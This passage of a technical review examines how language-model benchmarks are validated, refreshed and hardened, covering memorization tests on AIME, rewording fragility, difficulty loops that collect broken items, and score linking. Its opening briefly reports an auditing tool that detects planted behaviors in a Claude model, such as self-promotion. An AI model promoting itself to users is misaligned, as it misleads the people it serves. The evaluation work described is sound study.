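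To validate the tool, the researchers instructed a Claude model to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, and hid the instructions from both the agent and the judge. They compared it with the same model without those instructions, in 50 conversations each. The modified model scored clearly higher for every behavior except self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the modified one, so there was no difference for the tool to detect.

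This is the behavioral version of the known-order test, and it has a similar weakness. A model instructed to show a behavior should be much easier to recognize than a slight difference between two ordinary models, just as ranking Vicuna below DeepSeek-V3 is easier than ranking two leading models.

Gupta and colleagues also compared different judges' ratings of 40 conversations with human ratings. Claude Opus 4.1's ratings had the highest rank correlation with the human ones, at 0.86. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Opus 4.1.

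Rankings of ordinary models were less stable. In a test of whether models favor themselves when judging options, the researchers ranked four Claude models under different settings and measured agreement using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the models running the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably, so the finding about Sonnet 4.5 is much more reliable than any claim about the others.

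The results also depend on which agent conducts the conversations. When GPT-5 conducted them, the average ratings of the increasingly cheerful model and the ordinary one differed by only 1 point, compared with about 6 points for other agents. A low score can therefore mean that the test failed to provoke the behavior.

### Quality ratings from models

It is simpler to ask language models whether a benchmark is good. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, generated data-analysis tasks in three scientific fields, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as separate generators. The same two models then rated the tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the answer was clear and checkable, whether the task was scientifically useful and whether it suited an agent. These are the average ratings:

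| Field | Human-written | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| Materials science | 2.54 | 3.87 | 4.06 |
| Clinical imaging | 2.23 | 3.07 | 4.02 |

Opus 4.8 also rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks above its own, so the judges did not simply prefer their own work. They may still share a preference for tasks written by models. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 with each other. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the results, but a shared preference would produce the same agreement.

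In materials science, the human-written tasks had a low average but scored 4.76 for having a clear, checkable answer, compared with 3.49 and 3.93 for the generated ones. Their average was low because the judges found them less useful and less suited to agents. The system was designed to produce tasks that need an agent, so its tasks could be expected to do well on suitability for agents. The judges worked from the questions and data files, so a wrong reference answer would not necessarily have lowered a rating.

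The scores of the tested models reveal a problem that the ratings do not. These are average accuracies over the three fields:

| Tested model | On Opus 4.8's tasks | On GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 84.7% |
| Average of ten models | 66.2% | 75.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by about 8 points on tasks generated by Opus 4.8 but trails it by about 6 on tasks it generated itself. Opus 4.8 also does unusually badly on its own tasks. It scores 20 points lower on them than on GPT-5.6 Sol's, while the average model scores 9 points lower. This is probably because each generator also attempted its own tasks during construction, and the system kept revising them until the generator failed. A fair comparison should therefore leave out the model that generated the tasks, or at least report its score separately.

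## Replacing items at the same difficulty

When items leak, a builder usually wants to replace them with new ones that measure the same thing at the same difficulty. Otherwise, a change in a model's score may come from the new items instead of the model.

### What a replacement should preserve

The most direct test is to have the generator produce several versions with different random choices and run the same models on all of them. Four properties should stay roughly the same:

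| Property | What to compare between versions |
|---|---|
| Mean score | Each model's score and the average over all models |
| Spread | The range or standard deviation of the models' scores |
| Model order | A rank correlation, or the share of model pairs in the same order |
| Kinds of failure | Pass rates by topic, skill or type of question |

Some variation is unavoidable. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% and each version has 500 unrelated items, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two versions is

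√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.5 points

Chance alone will therefore produce a gap of more than 5 points about one time in twenty. If larger gaps are common, the generator's versions differ in difficulty.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, a generator of safety and privacy tests, combine two of these properties in one score:

stability = (1 + *τ*) ÷ 2

discrimination = share of model pairs more than 1 point apart

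quality = 2 × stability × discrimination ÷ (stability + discrimination)

Here *τ* is Kendall's correlation between the model rankings on two versions of a benchmark. A benchmark on which all models score the same gets a quality of 0, as it should. The formula doesn't give a near-zero quality for unstable rankings, although Deniz and colleagues expect it to. Two unrelated rankings have a *τ* of about 0 and so a stability of 0.5. With perfect discrimination, this gives a quality of 0.67. A benchmark builder should therefore report stability and discrimination separately.

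Model order is easy to preserve when the models are far apart. *SpaceAct* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, drew its puzzles with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) and ran three models on four types of puzzle:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.8 | 52.6 | 48.4 |

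The models ranked in the same order on every draw, but the closest two were always at least 13 points apart. Gemini 4 Argon's score varied by almost 7 points across draws, so redrawing the items could easily have reversed the order of two models only 3 points apart.

### A time-series benchmark redrawn ten times

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with models that forecast time series, such as electricity use. Their method takes stretches of real data and strengthens one feature, such as a trend, by a random amount. They drew ten versions of each of three suites, one each for short, medium and long forecasts. They measured each model's forecast error and how closely its forecasts followed the strengthened feature.

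On the short suite, the rank correlation between two versions averaged 0.987 on both measures. On the other two suites, the order of the models never changed. Scores also varied little across the ten versions. The standard deviation was at most 0.56% of a model's average for forecast error and at most 2.15% for the other measure.

A correlation of 0.987 amounts to very little reordering. The short suite had seven models, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of seven lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to

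1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (7 × 48) ≈ 0.964

If one such swap occurred in two of the ten versions, 16 of the 45 pairs of versions would disagree, and the average would be 0.987. The two leading models, TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0, both had an average forecast error of 1.29, so a swap between them would mean little.

But Zhang and colleagues redrew only the random amounts and kept the same stretches of real data in every version, to isolate the effect of the redraws. The result shows that the random amounts hardly affect the ranking, but it doesn't show that new data would produce the same ranking. A model that saw the original data in training may also keep much of its advantage in every version.

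### A medical benchmark regenerated from new patients

In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) replaced the source material as well. Their benchmark, BRIE, tests whether a model can answer a doctor's questions about a newly admitted patient using the patient's earlier notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 675 questions with reference answers from the records of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care, and the researchers kept 508 after physicians reviewed them.

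They then ran the same generator on the records of 100 patients admitted in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original, and used all 1,000 questions without review:

| Version | Questions | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, after review | 508 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original, before review | 675 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| New patients, no review | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

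Fact recall is the share of facts in the reference answer that the response contains. Fact precision is the share of facts in the response that the reference answer contains.

The model also failed in similar ways on the old and new versions. In both, it left out more facts when it had to combine notes from several visits, follow a condition over time or find evidence far back in the record. The distribution of recall within these groups did not differ significantly between the versions.

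This is encouraging, but it covers only one hospital system and one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, with four ways of selecting notes. Testing one model can't establish whether the spread or order of models would stay the same. The main statistical test was also one-sided, with a margin of 5 points, so it could rule out a large change in only one direction. To show that two versions are equally difficult, a builder has to rule out large changes in both directions.

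The stable average also provides little evidence about the quality of the new questions. Physicians judged about 16% of the original 675 questions clinically irrelevant, but average recall was 0.73 with or without them. Nobody reviewed the 2026 questions, so the small drop could come from harder records or from more faulty reference answers. Memorization is an unlikely cause because the original records were not public.

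### Why scores fall on fresh items

When the old items are public, a lower score on new ones has three possible explanations, each with a different consequence:

- **The models had memorized old items.** The new score is then the better measure of ability.
- **The new items are harder.** Both scores may be valid, but they are not comparable.
- **The new items are flawed.** The old score is then more trustworthy.

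The old and new benchmarks can also rank models differently because the old one measured something else. Deniz and colleagues compared how 24 models ranked on an existing collection of safety tests and on newly generated harmful requests. The rankings were unrelated, with a *τ* of −0.016. But the existing collection combined seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of harmful language in their responses. With only the seven refusal tests, *τ* rose to 0.670, so most of the disagreement came from combining the two kinds of test rather than from memorization.

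### How VeRA uses control benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues used control benchmarks to separate the explanations. Sixteen models attempted the old items from four mathematics benchmarks and new versions that keep the computation but change the values, names and wording:

| Benchmark | Hard for these models | Widely circulated | Old items | New items | Change in points (95% interval) | Models that fell |
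|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | Yes | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 (−0.9 to +1.6) | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | Yes | Much less | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 (−3.0 to +0.9) | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | Yes, for less time | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 (−9.8 to −4.3) | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 (−17.0 to −11.4) | 16 of 16 |

Beyond-AIME is the most important control. Its problems are at least as hard as AIME's and went through the same rewriting process, but models are less likely to have seen them. If the process had produced harder or flawed items, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen by a similar amount. Subtracting its small drop from the AIME 2024 drop leaves 13.2 points, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 16.4. Flaws are also unlikely because experts accepted every AIME and Beyond-AIME item.

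GSM8K has circulated widely, but its problems are easy enough for models to solve without having seen them before. The results on GSM8K therefore mainly show that the rewriting does not spoil easy items.

The benchmarks started from different accuracies, so it is worth checking whether the controls could have revealed a general rise in difficulty. On AIME 2024, the ratio of right to wrong answers fell from 5.4 to 2.4, or to 43% of its old value. In a simple item response model, making every item harder by the same amount multiplies this ratio by the same factor. Applying it to the controls gives a rough prediction:

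| Control | Old items | New items, if equally harder | New items, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 37.8% | 57.3% |

Both controls would have shown a clear drop, so a general rise in difficulty cannot explain the AIME result.

The difference between the two AIME years is also consistent with memorization, since the 2025 problems had circulated for less time. Larger edits to the 2024 problems do not explain it, because the average edit was 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025 on a scale that combines changes in numbers and text. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that the size of an edit does not measure how much harder it makes a problem.

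Other generators produced the same pattern:

| Generator | Drop on AIME 2024 | Drop on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.1 points | 6.3 points |

A peculiarity of GPT-5 therefore cannot explain the drops. But all three generators started from the same 30 problems for each year. If the AIME 2024 problems have unusually convenient numbers, any generator would make them harder by changing the numbers. The confidence intervals do not account for this risk because they reflect differences between models, not between problems. A drop of 14 points is only about four of the 30 problems.

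Two failures that Cheng and colleagues describe show why matching difficulty matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved a seed item about coloring an 8-sided polygon but failed the new item, which used a 12-sided one. The seed requires cases with up to four corners of one color and the new item up to six, so the new item is harder. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, then failed on a 1 × 2 grid because it treated the grid as 2 × 2. Extra difficulty can hardly explain that mistake, but reliance on a remembered solution could.

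GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, is also hard and widely used, but average accuracy was nearly the same on the old questions (79.3%) and the new ones (79.4%). Cheng and colleagues do not count it as a control because no program computed its answers. The new questions also keep the multiple-choice format, so a model might still recognize the right option.

### Changes in model order

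Fresh items affected some models much more than others. On AIME 2024, the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. MiniMax M2 lost 29.0 points, twice the average loss, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

GLM-4.6's drop in score is better evidence than its fall in rank, because fourth and twelfth place on the new items were less than 4 points apart. MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6 had the two largest drops in both AIME years, but each lost only about 2 points on Beyond-AIME. A general weakness with reworded problems would have caused large drops there too, so familiar problems had probably inflated these two models' AIME scores more than other models' scores.

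A good replacement can still produce a low rank correlation when the models' scores are close together. The lowest of the four correlations was 0.71, on GSM8K, where the average score hardly changed. All 16 models had scored between 93.9% and 95.6% on the old items, so tiny changes in score were enough to reorder them.

### What the experiment cannot prove

Cheng and colleagues describe their result as evidence of familiarity, which is broader than memorization of exact answers. A model's training data may have included a problem with its answer, a discussion of the method or many close variants. Any of these could raise scores on the old items more than on the new ones. Researchers would need the training data to establish which it included, and only the developers have it.

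Cheng and colleagues propose a test that does not need those data. A builder would regenerate two problem sets, an older one and one published after every tested model's training data ended. If familiarity is the cause, scores should fall only on the older set. The two sets would need to be similar in difficulty and style, and large enough that a few unusual problems could not determine the result.

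### Stable averages can hide changes on individual items

Even if the average stays the same, a model may pass different items than before. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this by rewording 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. One language model wrote the rewordings, for example by making a question more polite or setting it in a farmer's market, and another discarded any that changed the answer. Eight open models then answered the original problems and an average of about 20 rewordings of each, and a judge graded the responses.

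Qwen3-8B solved 48.0% of the original GSM8K problems. On 43.6% of all the problems, it solved the original but failed at least one rewording. On another 40.8%, it failed the original but solved at least one rewording. These gains and losses almost cancel, but the model got the same result on every version of only 15.6% of the problems.

These figures overstate the effect of replacing each item once, because they count a change on any of many rewordings. Across the study, the result changed at least once on 67.2% of problems, and a single rewording was enough to detect the change on 30% of those. Replacing each item once would therefore change the result on about 20% of problems.

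A calculation with one type of rewording shows how such changes can leave the average intact. Rewriting problems in symbols turned 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right. If these rates applied to a model that solves 44 of 100 old items, the results would be:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 45 | 56 |
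| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The score is 44% both times, but 22 results have changed.

When problems were reworded, stronger models lost more correct answers than they gained. GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 94.8% of the original GSM8K problems, failed at least one rewording of 56.8% of all problems and gained on only 4.2%. Much of this difference arises because a model with few wrong answers has few to recover. Uncertainty also explains some of the losses. Models lost 38.1% of the right answers in which they had the least confidence, but also 18.5% of those in which they had the most.

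To find out how far the results depended on the models that wrote, checked and graded the rewordings, Thakur and colleagues repeated the study with different ones:

| Generator | Validator | Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | 45.9% | 28.8% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 34.5% | 27.2% |
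| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 34.0% | 25.9% |

When other models filled the three roles, changes in both directions appeared every time, and the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.98). The losses shrank by about a quarter, however, so the size of the effect is less certain. No one checked the rewordings or the grades by hand, so the language models may all have missed the same faults.

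One example suggests such a fault. In a problem about the thickness of four books, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second. The rewording turns that difference into a question, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the rewording did not give the number elsewhere, Phi-4 was right and the validator should have rejected the item. This type of rewording, which breaks a problem into smaller questions, caused the largest loss of right answers, 48.9%.

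The VeRA results also suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to wording. Their average on GSM8K stayed at about 95% even though both the wording and the numbers had changed. Only about 5% of their original answers were wrong, so newly right answers could have offset only a small number of newly wrong ones.

A builder can measure the hidden changes directly by reporting how often each model solves the new version of an item it solved before. Cheng and colleagues recommend reporting this figure alongside the two averages. It needs a baseline, because a model may also fail an unchanged item on a second attempt. If a model solves 95% of the unchanged items again but only 80% of their new versions, the new versions account for about 15 points of the 20-point loss.

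## Making each round harder

Once the strongest models pass nearly every item, the builder needs to replace the items with harder ones. Most systems produce these in a loop. A generator proposes a harder item, a set of checks validates it, and target models attempt it. The system keeps the items that the target models often fail.

*BenchEvolver* runs this loop up to ten times for each seed item. Two target models attempt every valid candidate four times. The system accepts a candidate only if their pass rate puts it at a higher difficulty level than the seed and at least the same level as the last accepted version. The next iteration starts from the accepted candidate, and the generator's prompt lists reasoning errors that the target models have made.

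### Why the loop collects broken items

Like TRACE's difficulty filter, the loop favors broken items, because a wrong key or a vague question also makes models fail. Suppose a share *π* of the candidates is broken, a share *c* of the broken ones survives the loop, and a share *f* of all candidates survives. The share of broken items among the survivors is then

*θ* = *πc* ÷ *f*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items are broken, and the target models fail 45 of these and 190 of the 950 sound ones. The loop keeps the 235 items the models fail, so the share of broken items rises from 5% to 19%. If better target models still fail the 45 broken items but only 48 of the sound ones, the loop keeps 93 items, and 48% of them are broken.

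*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose labels people have since rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among images that one classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. A builder hopes to find correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no model recognized anything that was there, but these made up only 11% of the last group. The percentages will differ for generated questions, but the mechanism is the same.

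The effect was smaller in a test on questions about images. In *MMGist* (2026), 12 models all failed the same 695 of 23,250 items from existing benchmarks, and a manual check found faults in 27.8% of the 695. Many of the others may just be hard.

People who write tasks by hand can make the same mistake. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, describes authors who start with a prompt that works and remove words until the model fails. The task is then hard because it leaves out information, which is rarely the difficulty the author meant to test.

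Validating candidates before the target models see them reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the checks cut the share of broken candidates from 5% to 1% in the first example, about 4% of the survivors are still broken. People should therefore review the items that the loop keeps, even if an earlier sample of candidates looked clean. ImageNet-A, a set of images that a classifier had failed, suggests that this can work. Annotators selected clear pictures after the automatic filter, and a later audit put the share of wrong labels at 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. (The filter also let the classifier choose among only 200 labels, which weakens the effect.)

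### BenchEvolver's harder problems

*BenchEvolver* applied its loop to the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The target models already solved 57 of the 80 hard problems reliably, and the system produced 55 harder versions from 43 of these. Across eight models, average success fell from 87.0% on the seed problems to 45.7% on the new ones. On the medium problems, it fell from 96.5% to 69.6%.

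The gap between the best and worst models' scores also widened, from 23 points on the hard seeds to 41 points on the new problems.

To turn these problems into a benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, the researchers added two filters:

- **Human review.** Reviewers checked each new problem for correctness and rated its quality and novelty by the standards of programming olympiads. A problem needed at least 3 out of 5.
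- **Difficulty.** The combined pass rate of the eight models had to lie between 5% and 75%. With four attempts per model, this means between 2 and 24 passes out of 32.

Of the 90 new problems, 64 passed both filters. The researchers added 27 original LiveCodeBench problems that were hard enough, for a total of 91. Scores range from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5.

The lower limit on the pass rate removes problems that almost every attempt fails, where broken problems are concentrated. It also removes sound problems that only the next generation of models could solve, so the benchmark may saturate sooner. The upper limit partly explains the low scores. The filter was based on the same eight models that were then scored, so their average could not have exceeded 75%. With only 91 problems, GPT-5.5's lead of 3.5 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

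A separate study is better evidence that the new problems are harder. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 207 new problems mixed with their seeds, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated the new problems 3.21 for difficulty on average, compared with 1.83 for the seeds. They also rated the new problems clearer, at 4.83 compared with 4.45, which suggests that vague wording did not cause the models' failures. These ratings would not reveal a wrong test, however.

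### Selection against particular models

A loop can also be unfair to the models it targets. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidates, but only 40 are solved by both. If the loop keeps the 40 candidates that A fails, A scores 0% and B, which solves 20 of them, scores 50%, even though the models are equally good and every item may be sound. If the loop instead keeps the 60 candidates that at least one model fails, both score 33%.

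For the hard problems in *BenchEvolver*, the targets were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the generator:

| Model | Target? | Seeds | New problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 97.1% | 62.3% | −34.8 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | No | 74.4% | 58.6% | −15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 96.5% | 56.8% | −39.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 87.8% | 50.5% | −37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 94.8% | 49.7% | −45.1 |
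| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 82.0% | 43.2% | −38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 83.7% | 23.2% | −60.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 79.7% | 21.7% | −58.0 |

The two target models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 42.4 points on average and the other six lost 40.9, so being a target made little difference overall. This comparison may hide some bias, because four of the other six come from the same two developers as the targets and may share their weaknesses. The results for the remaining two models were mixed. Qwen-3.7-Max rose from last place to second, which would fit a loop that selected problems especially hard for the targets, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell the most of all eight models.

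The test conditions could also explain part of the pattern. Every request had a 600-second limit, and the models ran with different reasoning settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a high setting and may have run out of time on the longer problems. A similar fault could have lowered Qwen-3.7-Max's score on the seeds.

Qwen-3.7-Max did not do unusually well elsewhere either. On the medium problems, where the targets were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, it lost 30.7 points, slightly more than average. On LiveCodeBench-Plus it came fifth, behind both models used as targets for the hard problems. The results therefore show that the loop can reorder models substantially, but not that the choice of targets caused the reordering.

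A builder could test this by making two versions from the same seeds with the same generator, one with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as targets and the other with Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Qwen-3.7-Max did well only on the first version, selection would explain its rise. If it did well on both, it would probably be good at such problems. The builder could also run models that were targets for neither version, to check whether the choice of targets affects how other models rank. If these models ranked in the same order on both versions, a builder could use either one to compare new models.

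Claude models were natural candidates for the target set, but the researchers left them out because they scored slightly lower and because including them might have led the loop to focus on weaknesses specific to Claude. The same concern applies to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the eight models the researchers tested was a Claude model.

### Using several target models

*ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) draws its target models from a larger pool to limit bias toward any one model. GPT-4o rewrites each item several times and checks the answers. Three models then attempt each rewrite, and the system favors the rewrites on which they do worst on average. The three are drawn at random from a pool of six, with each model used about equally often. The best model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. Human experts judged 96 of 100 sampled items correct.

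Using three models per candidate produced harder items than using one, with an average drop on GSM8K of 33 points instead of 24. It is less clear that using three reduced bias, since the drops were no more even, ranging from 13 to 48 points with three models and from 6 to 35 with one. Mistral-7B lost the least in both versions and rose from fifth place to third. The one-model version probably drew a different model for each item. If so, neither version singled out one model across the whole benchmark. All six models also helped to select the items, so the experiment had no held-out models.

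Liu and colleagues report that fairness on GSM8K improved from 84.8 to 87.8. They define fairness as 100 minus the average distance of the models' failure rates from their mean. That distance is also their measure of separability, which fell from 15.2 to 12.2, so a benchmark can score higher on fairness only by separating models less. A low fairness score may mean that the items are biased or that some models are better than others.

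### Aiming between two models

A different approach is to look for items that one model passes and another fails. In *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model first puts four trial questions to two other models to find out how they differ. It then writes a mathematics question that exactly one of them should solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the question three times, and the result counts only if its three answers agree.

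This target discourages broken questions, because both models will usually fail them. But an ambiguous question can still separate two models by chance.

Even the best of five question writers, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the target in only 44.9% of 1,900 sessions with 190 pairs of models. When it wrote questions without the trial round, it succeeded only 16.3% of the time, and 82% of the questions were too easy for the pair. Success was lowest when both models were strong, and the questions again tended to be too easy. Strong models are also where a saturated benchmark most needs new items.

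When only one model in a pair solved a question, it was the weaker model 8.8% of the time, which suggests that most of the questions reflect real differences in ability. This figure is somewhat too low, because Pratt and colleagues used results on the same questions to decide which model was weaker.

### VeRA's hardened items

GPT-5 wrote up to five candidates per seed for VeRA's harder items, which change the seed's computation. Cheng and colleagues had experts solve the 2,299 candidates that passed the altered-answer check. The experts accepted 75.4% at first and 95.1% after repairs. They had accepted all the AIME and Beyond-AIME items that kept the seed's computation, so changing the computation makes errors much more likely.

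For three of the four sources, GPT-5 also picked the candidate it considered hardest from a separate group of up to five per seed. The audit columns below cover the ordinary candidates:

| Source | Passed first audit | Passed after repair | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on hardened items | Accuracy on hardest picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 79.0% | 97.2% | 89.8% | 73.6% | none |
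| AIME 2024 II | 90.0% | 98.6% | 84.9% | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME | 73.0% | 93.2% | 58.3% | 59.5% | 55.0% |
| AMO-Bench | 63.5% | 88.9% | 31.8% | 44.6% | 40.2% |

(The accuracies are averages over 16 models and cover accepted items, except that the 73.6% for the oldest problems includes candidates that failed the audit.)

First-pass rates were lowest for the two hardest sources, Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench (olympiad problems chosen because strong models struggle with them). A builder who moves to harder seeds should therefore plan for more expert review per item.

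Choosing the hardest items also seems to have brought in more faulty ones. For all three sources, the hardest picks passed the first audit less often than ordinary candidates: 79% versus 90% for AIME 2024 II, 69% versus 73% for Beyond-AIME, and 54% versus 63.5% for AMO-Bench. None of these differences is conclusive alone, but they agree with the formula for the loop. Most of the extra difficulty was real, though. Among the items that experts finally accepted, the hardest picks were still 4 to 10 points harder than the others.

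Three of the 14 hardest picks from AIME 2024 II needed repair. No model solved them before or after the repair, so the pass rate could not show whether they were broken or just hard.

### Why difficulty settled near 57%

Hardening made the easy sources harder and the hardest source easier. The averages roughly follow a line:

accuracy on hardened items = 30 + 0.47 × accuracy on seeds

Seeds that models solve 85% of the time produce items that they solve about 70% of the time, while seeds that they solve 32% of the time produce items that they solve 45% of the time. On the line relating seed accuracy to item accuracy, the two are equal at 57%. This line is based on only four sources, and stronger models would presumably score higher on the same items, so 57% is not a general constant.

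Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons why the AMO-Bench items became easier:

- The builders of AMO-Bench kept only problems that strong models found hard. New problems do not go through that selection, so their difficulty tends to move back toward the average.
- A program must compute the answer. This favors versions that a solver can work out by listing cases, even if the seed needed an insight.
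- The check with altered answers removes items that the judge cannot verify, and these are often the hardest ones. For Beyond-AIME, it rejected 44.0% of the candidates whose programs had run correctly.

The experiment does not separate these causes. To measure the third, experts could solve a sample of the rejected candidates. If many were sound and very hard, the check would be removing the benchmark's best items, and a stronger judge should raise the difficulty.

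The check may also favor GPT-5, the judge, because it keeps only what GPT-5 can verify. This bias would be the opposite of that in a loop that keeps failures, which selects against its target models. On Beyond-AIME, GPT-5 scored 9.6 points higher on the hardened candidates than on the seeds, the largest gain of the 16 models, and rose from sixth place to first. The evidence is mixed, however, because GPT-5 showed no such advantage on the oldest AIME problems.

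Some of the drop on AIME 2024 II comes from the new problems being unfamiliar rather than harder. When Cheng and colleagues replaced all 30 AIME 2024 problems without trying to make them harder, average accuracy was 70.3%, close to the 68.7% on hardened versions of 14 of them. Only the hardest picks, at 58.6%, look clearly harder than the ordinary replacements. They also separate the leading models more. The top four were within 1.4 points of each other on the seeds and 11.5 points apart on the hardest picks, although that gap amounts to less than two of the 14 problems.

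### Whether harder items test the same skill

Making an item harder may change the skill it tests. One of the scientific programming tasks in *BenchEvolver* is to write a program that simulates a pendulum from known starting conditions. In the harder version, the program must work out unknown starting conditions and physical constants from scattered observations. A model could be excellent at the first task but poor at the second.

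In the blind study of programming problems, the experts also listed the algorithms and data structures that each problem required. The number of categories rose from 19 in the seeds to 30 in the new problems, and 95.6% of the seeds led to at least one new category. The researchers present this as greater diversity. Some of the rise is to be expected, because there were almost three times as many new problems as seeds. The rest may be welcome in a broad test of programming, but it means that lower scores reflect different skills as well as greater difficulty.

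Liu and colleagues try to keep the tested skill constant when an item is rewritten. A model first describes the skill that the original item tests, and a judge compares the rewritten item with this description. Experts reviewed 100 rewritten items and agreed that 95 still tested the original skill. In one published failure, the original was a problem about distances that required multiplication and subtraction. The rewritten version also required division, and it left out a time limit, which made it unsolvable.

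Even if every item is sound, a change in the mix of skills can move the average. Suppose a model solves 90% of search problems and 50% of problems about data structures:

| | Search problems | Data-structure problems | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old round | 70% of items | 30% of items | 78% |
| New round | 30% of items | 70% of items | 62% |

The score falls by 16 points although neither kind of problem has become harder. A loop that keeps the problems its target models fail tends to cause such shifts, because it finds more items in the areas where those models are weak.

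A builder can monitor coverage by setting each category's share before generation starts. Reviewers then label the items without knowing which round each came from, and the builder reports each category's share and pass rate. *BenchEvolver* has a weaker safeguard. It records accepted ideas and requires a larger gain in difficulty from a candidate that repeats one, which encourages variety but does not keep the mix of categories constant.

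If each category's share of the benchmark is fixed, categories where the target models rarely fail become hard to fill. The loop will find few hard items there, and most of those may be broken. The builder then has to accept easier items or reduce the category's share and report the reduction.

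## Comparing scores from different rounds

Suppose model A scored 60% in round 1 and a newer model, B, scores 50% in round 2. B may be worse, or round 2 may be harder. The builder can find out in two ways:

- **Keep some items in both rounds.** If A passed 45 of 100 common items and B passes 55, B is better on those items, and the other items in round 2 are harder than the ones they replaced.
- **Run some models on both rounds.** If A scores 42% on round 2, B leads it by 8 points on the same items.

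Either method answers the question for A and B. To compare every model from both rounds, the builder has to put the scores from both rounds on one scale, which test designers call linking.

### Linking with the item response model

In the item response model, a model's chance of passing an item depends on *a*(*t* − *b*), where *t* is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. This product stays the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination, or if we add the same number to every ability and difficulty, so the results alone cannot determine the scale's unit or zero. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2016) explains that separate analyses therefore produce separate scales. If researchers set the panel's average ability to 0 in each round, a panel of much stronger models in round 2 still gets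 an average of 0.

Two numbers, *A* and *B*, convert round 2's values to round 1's scale, marked here with a star:

*t*\* = *At* + *B*

*b*\* = *Ab* + *B*

*a*\* = *a* ÷ *A*

Suppose four items appear in both rounds:

| Common item | Difficulty on round 2's scale | Difficulty on round 1's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
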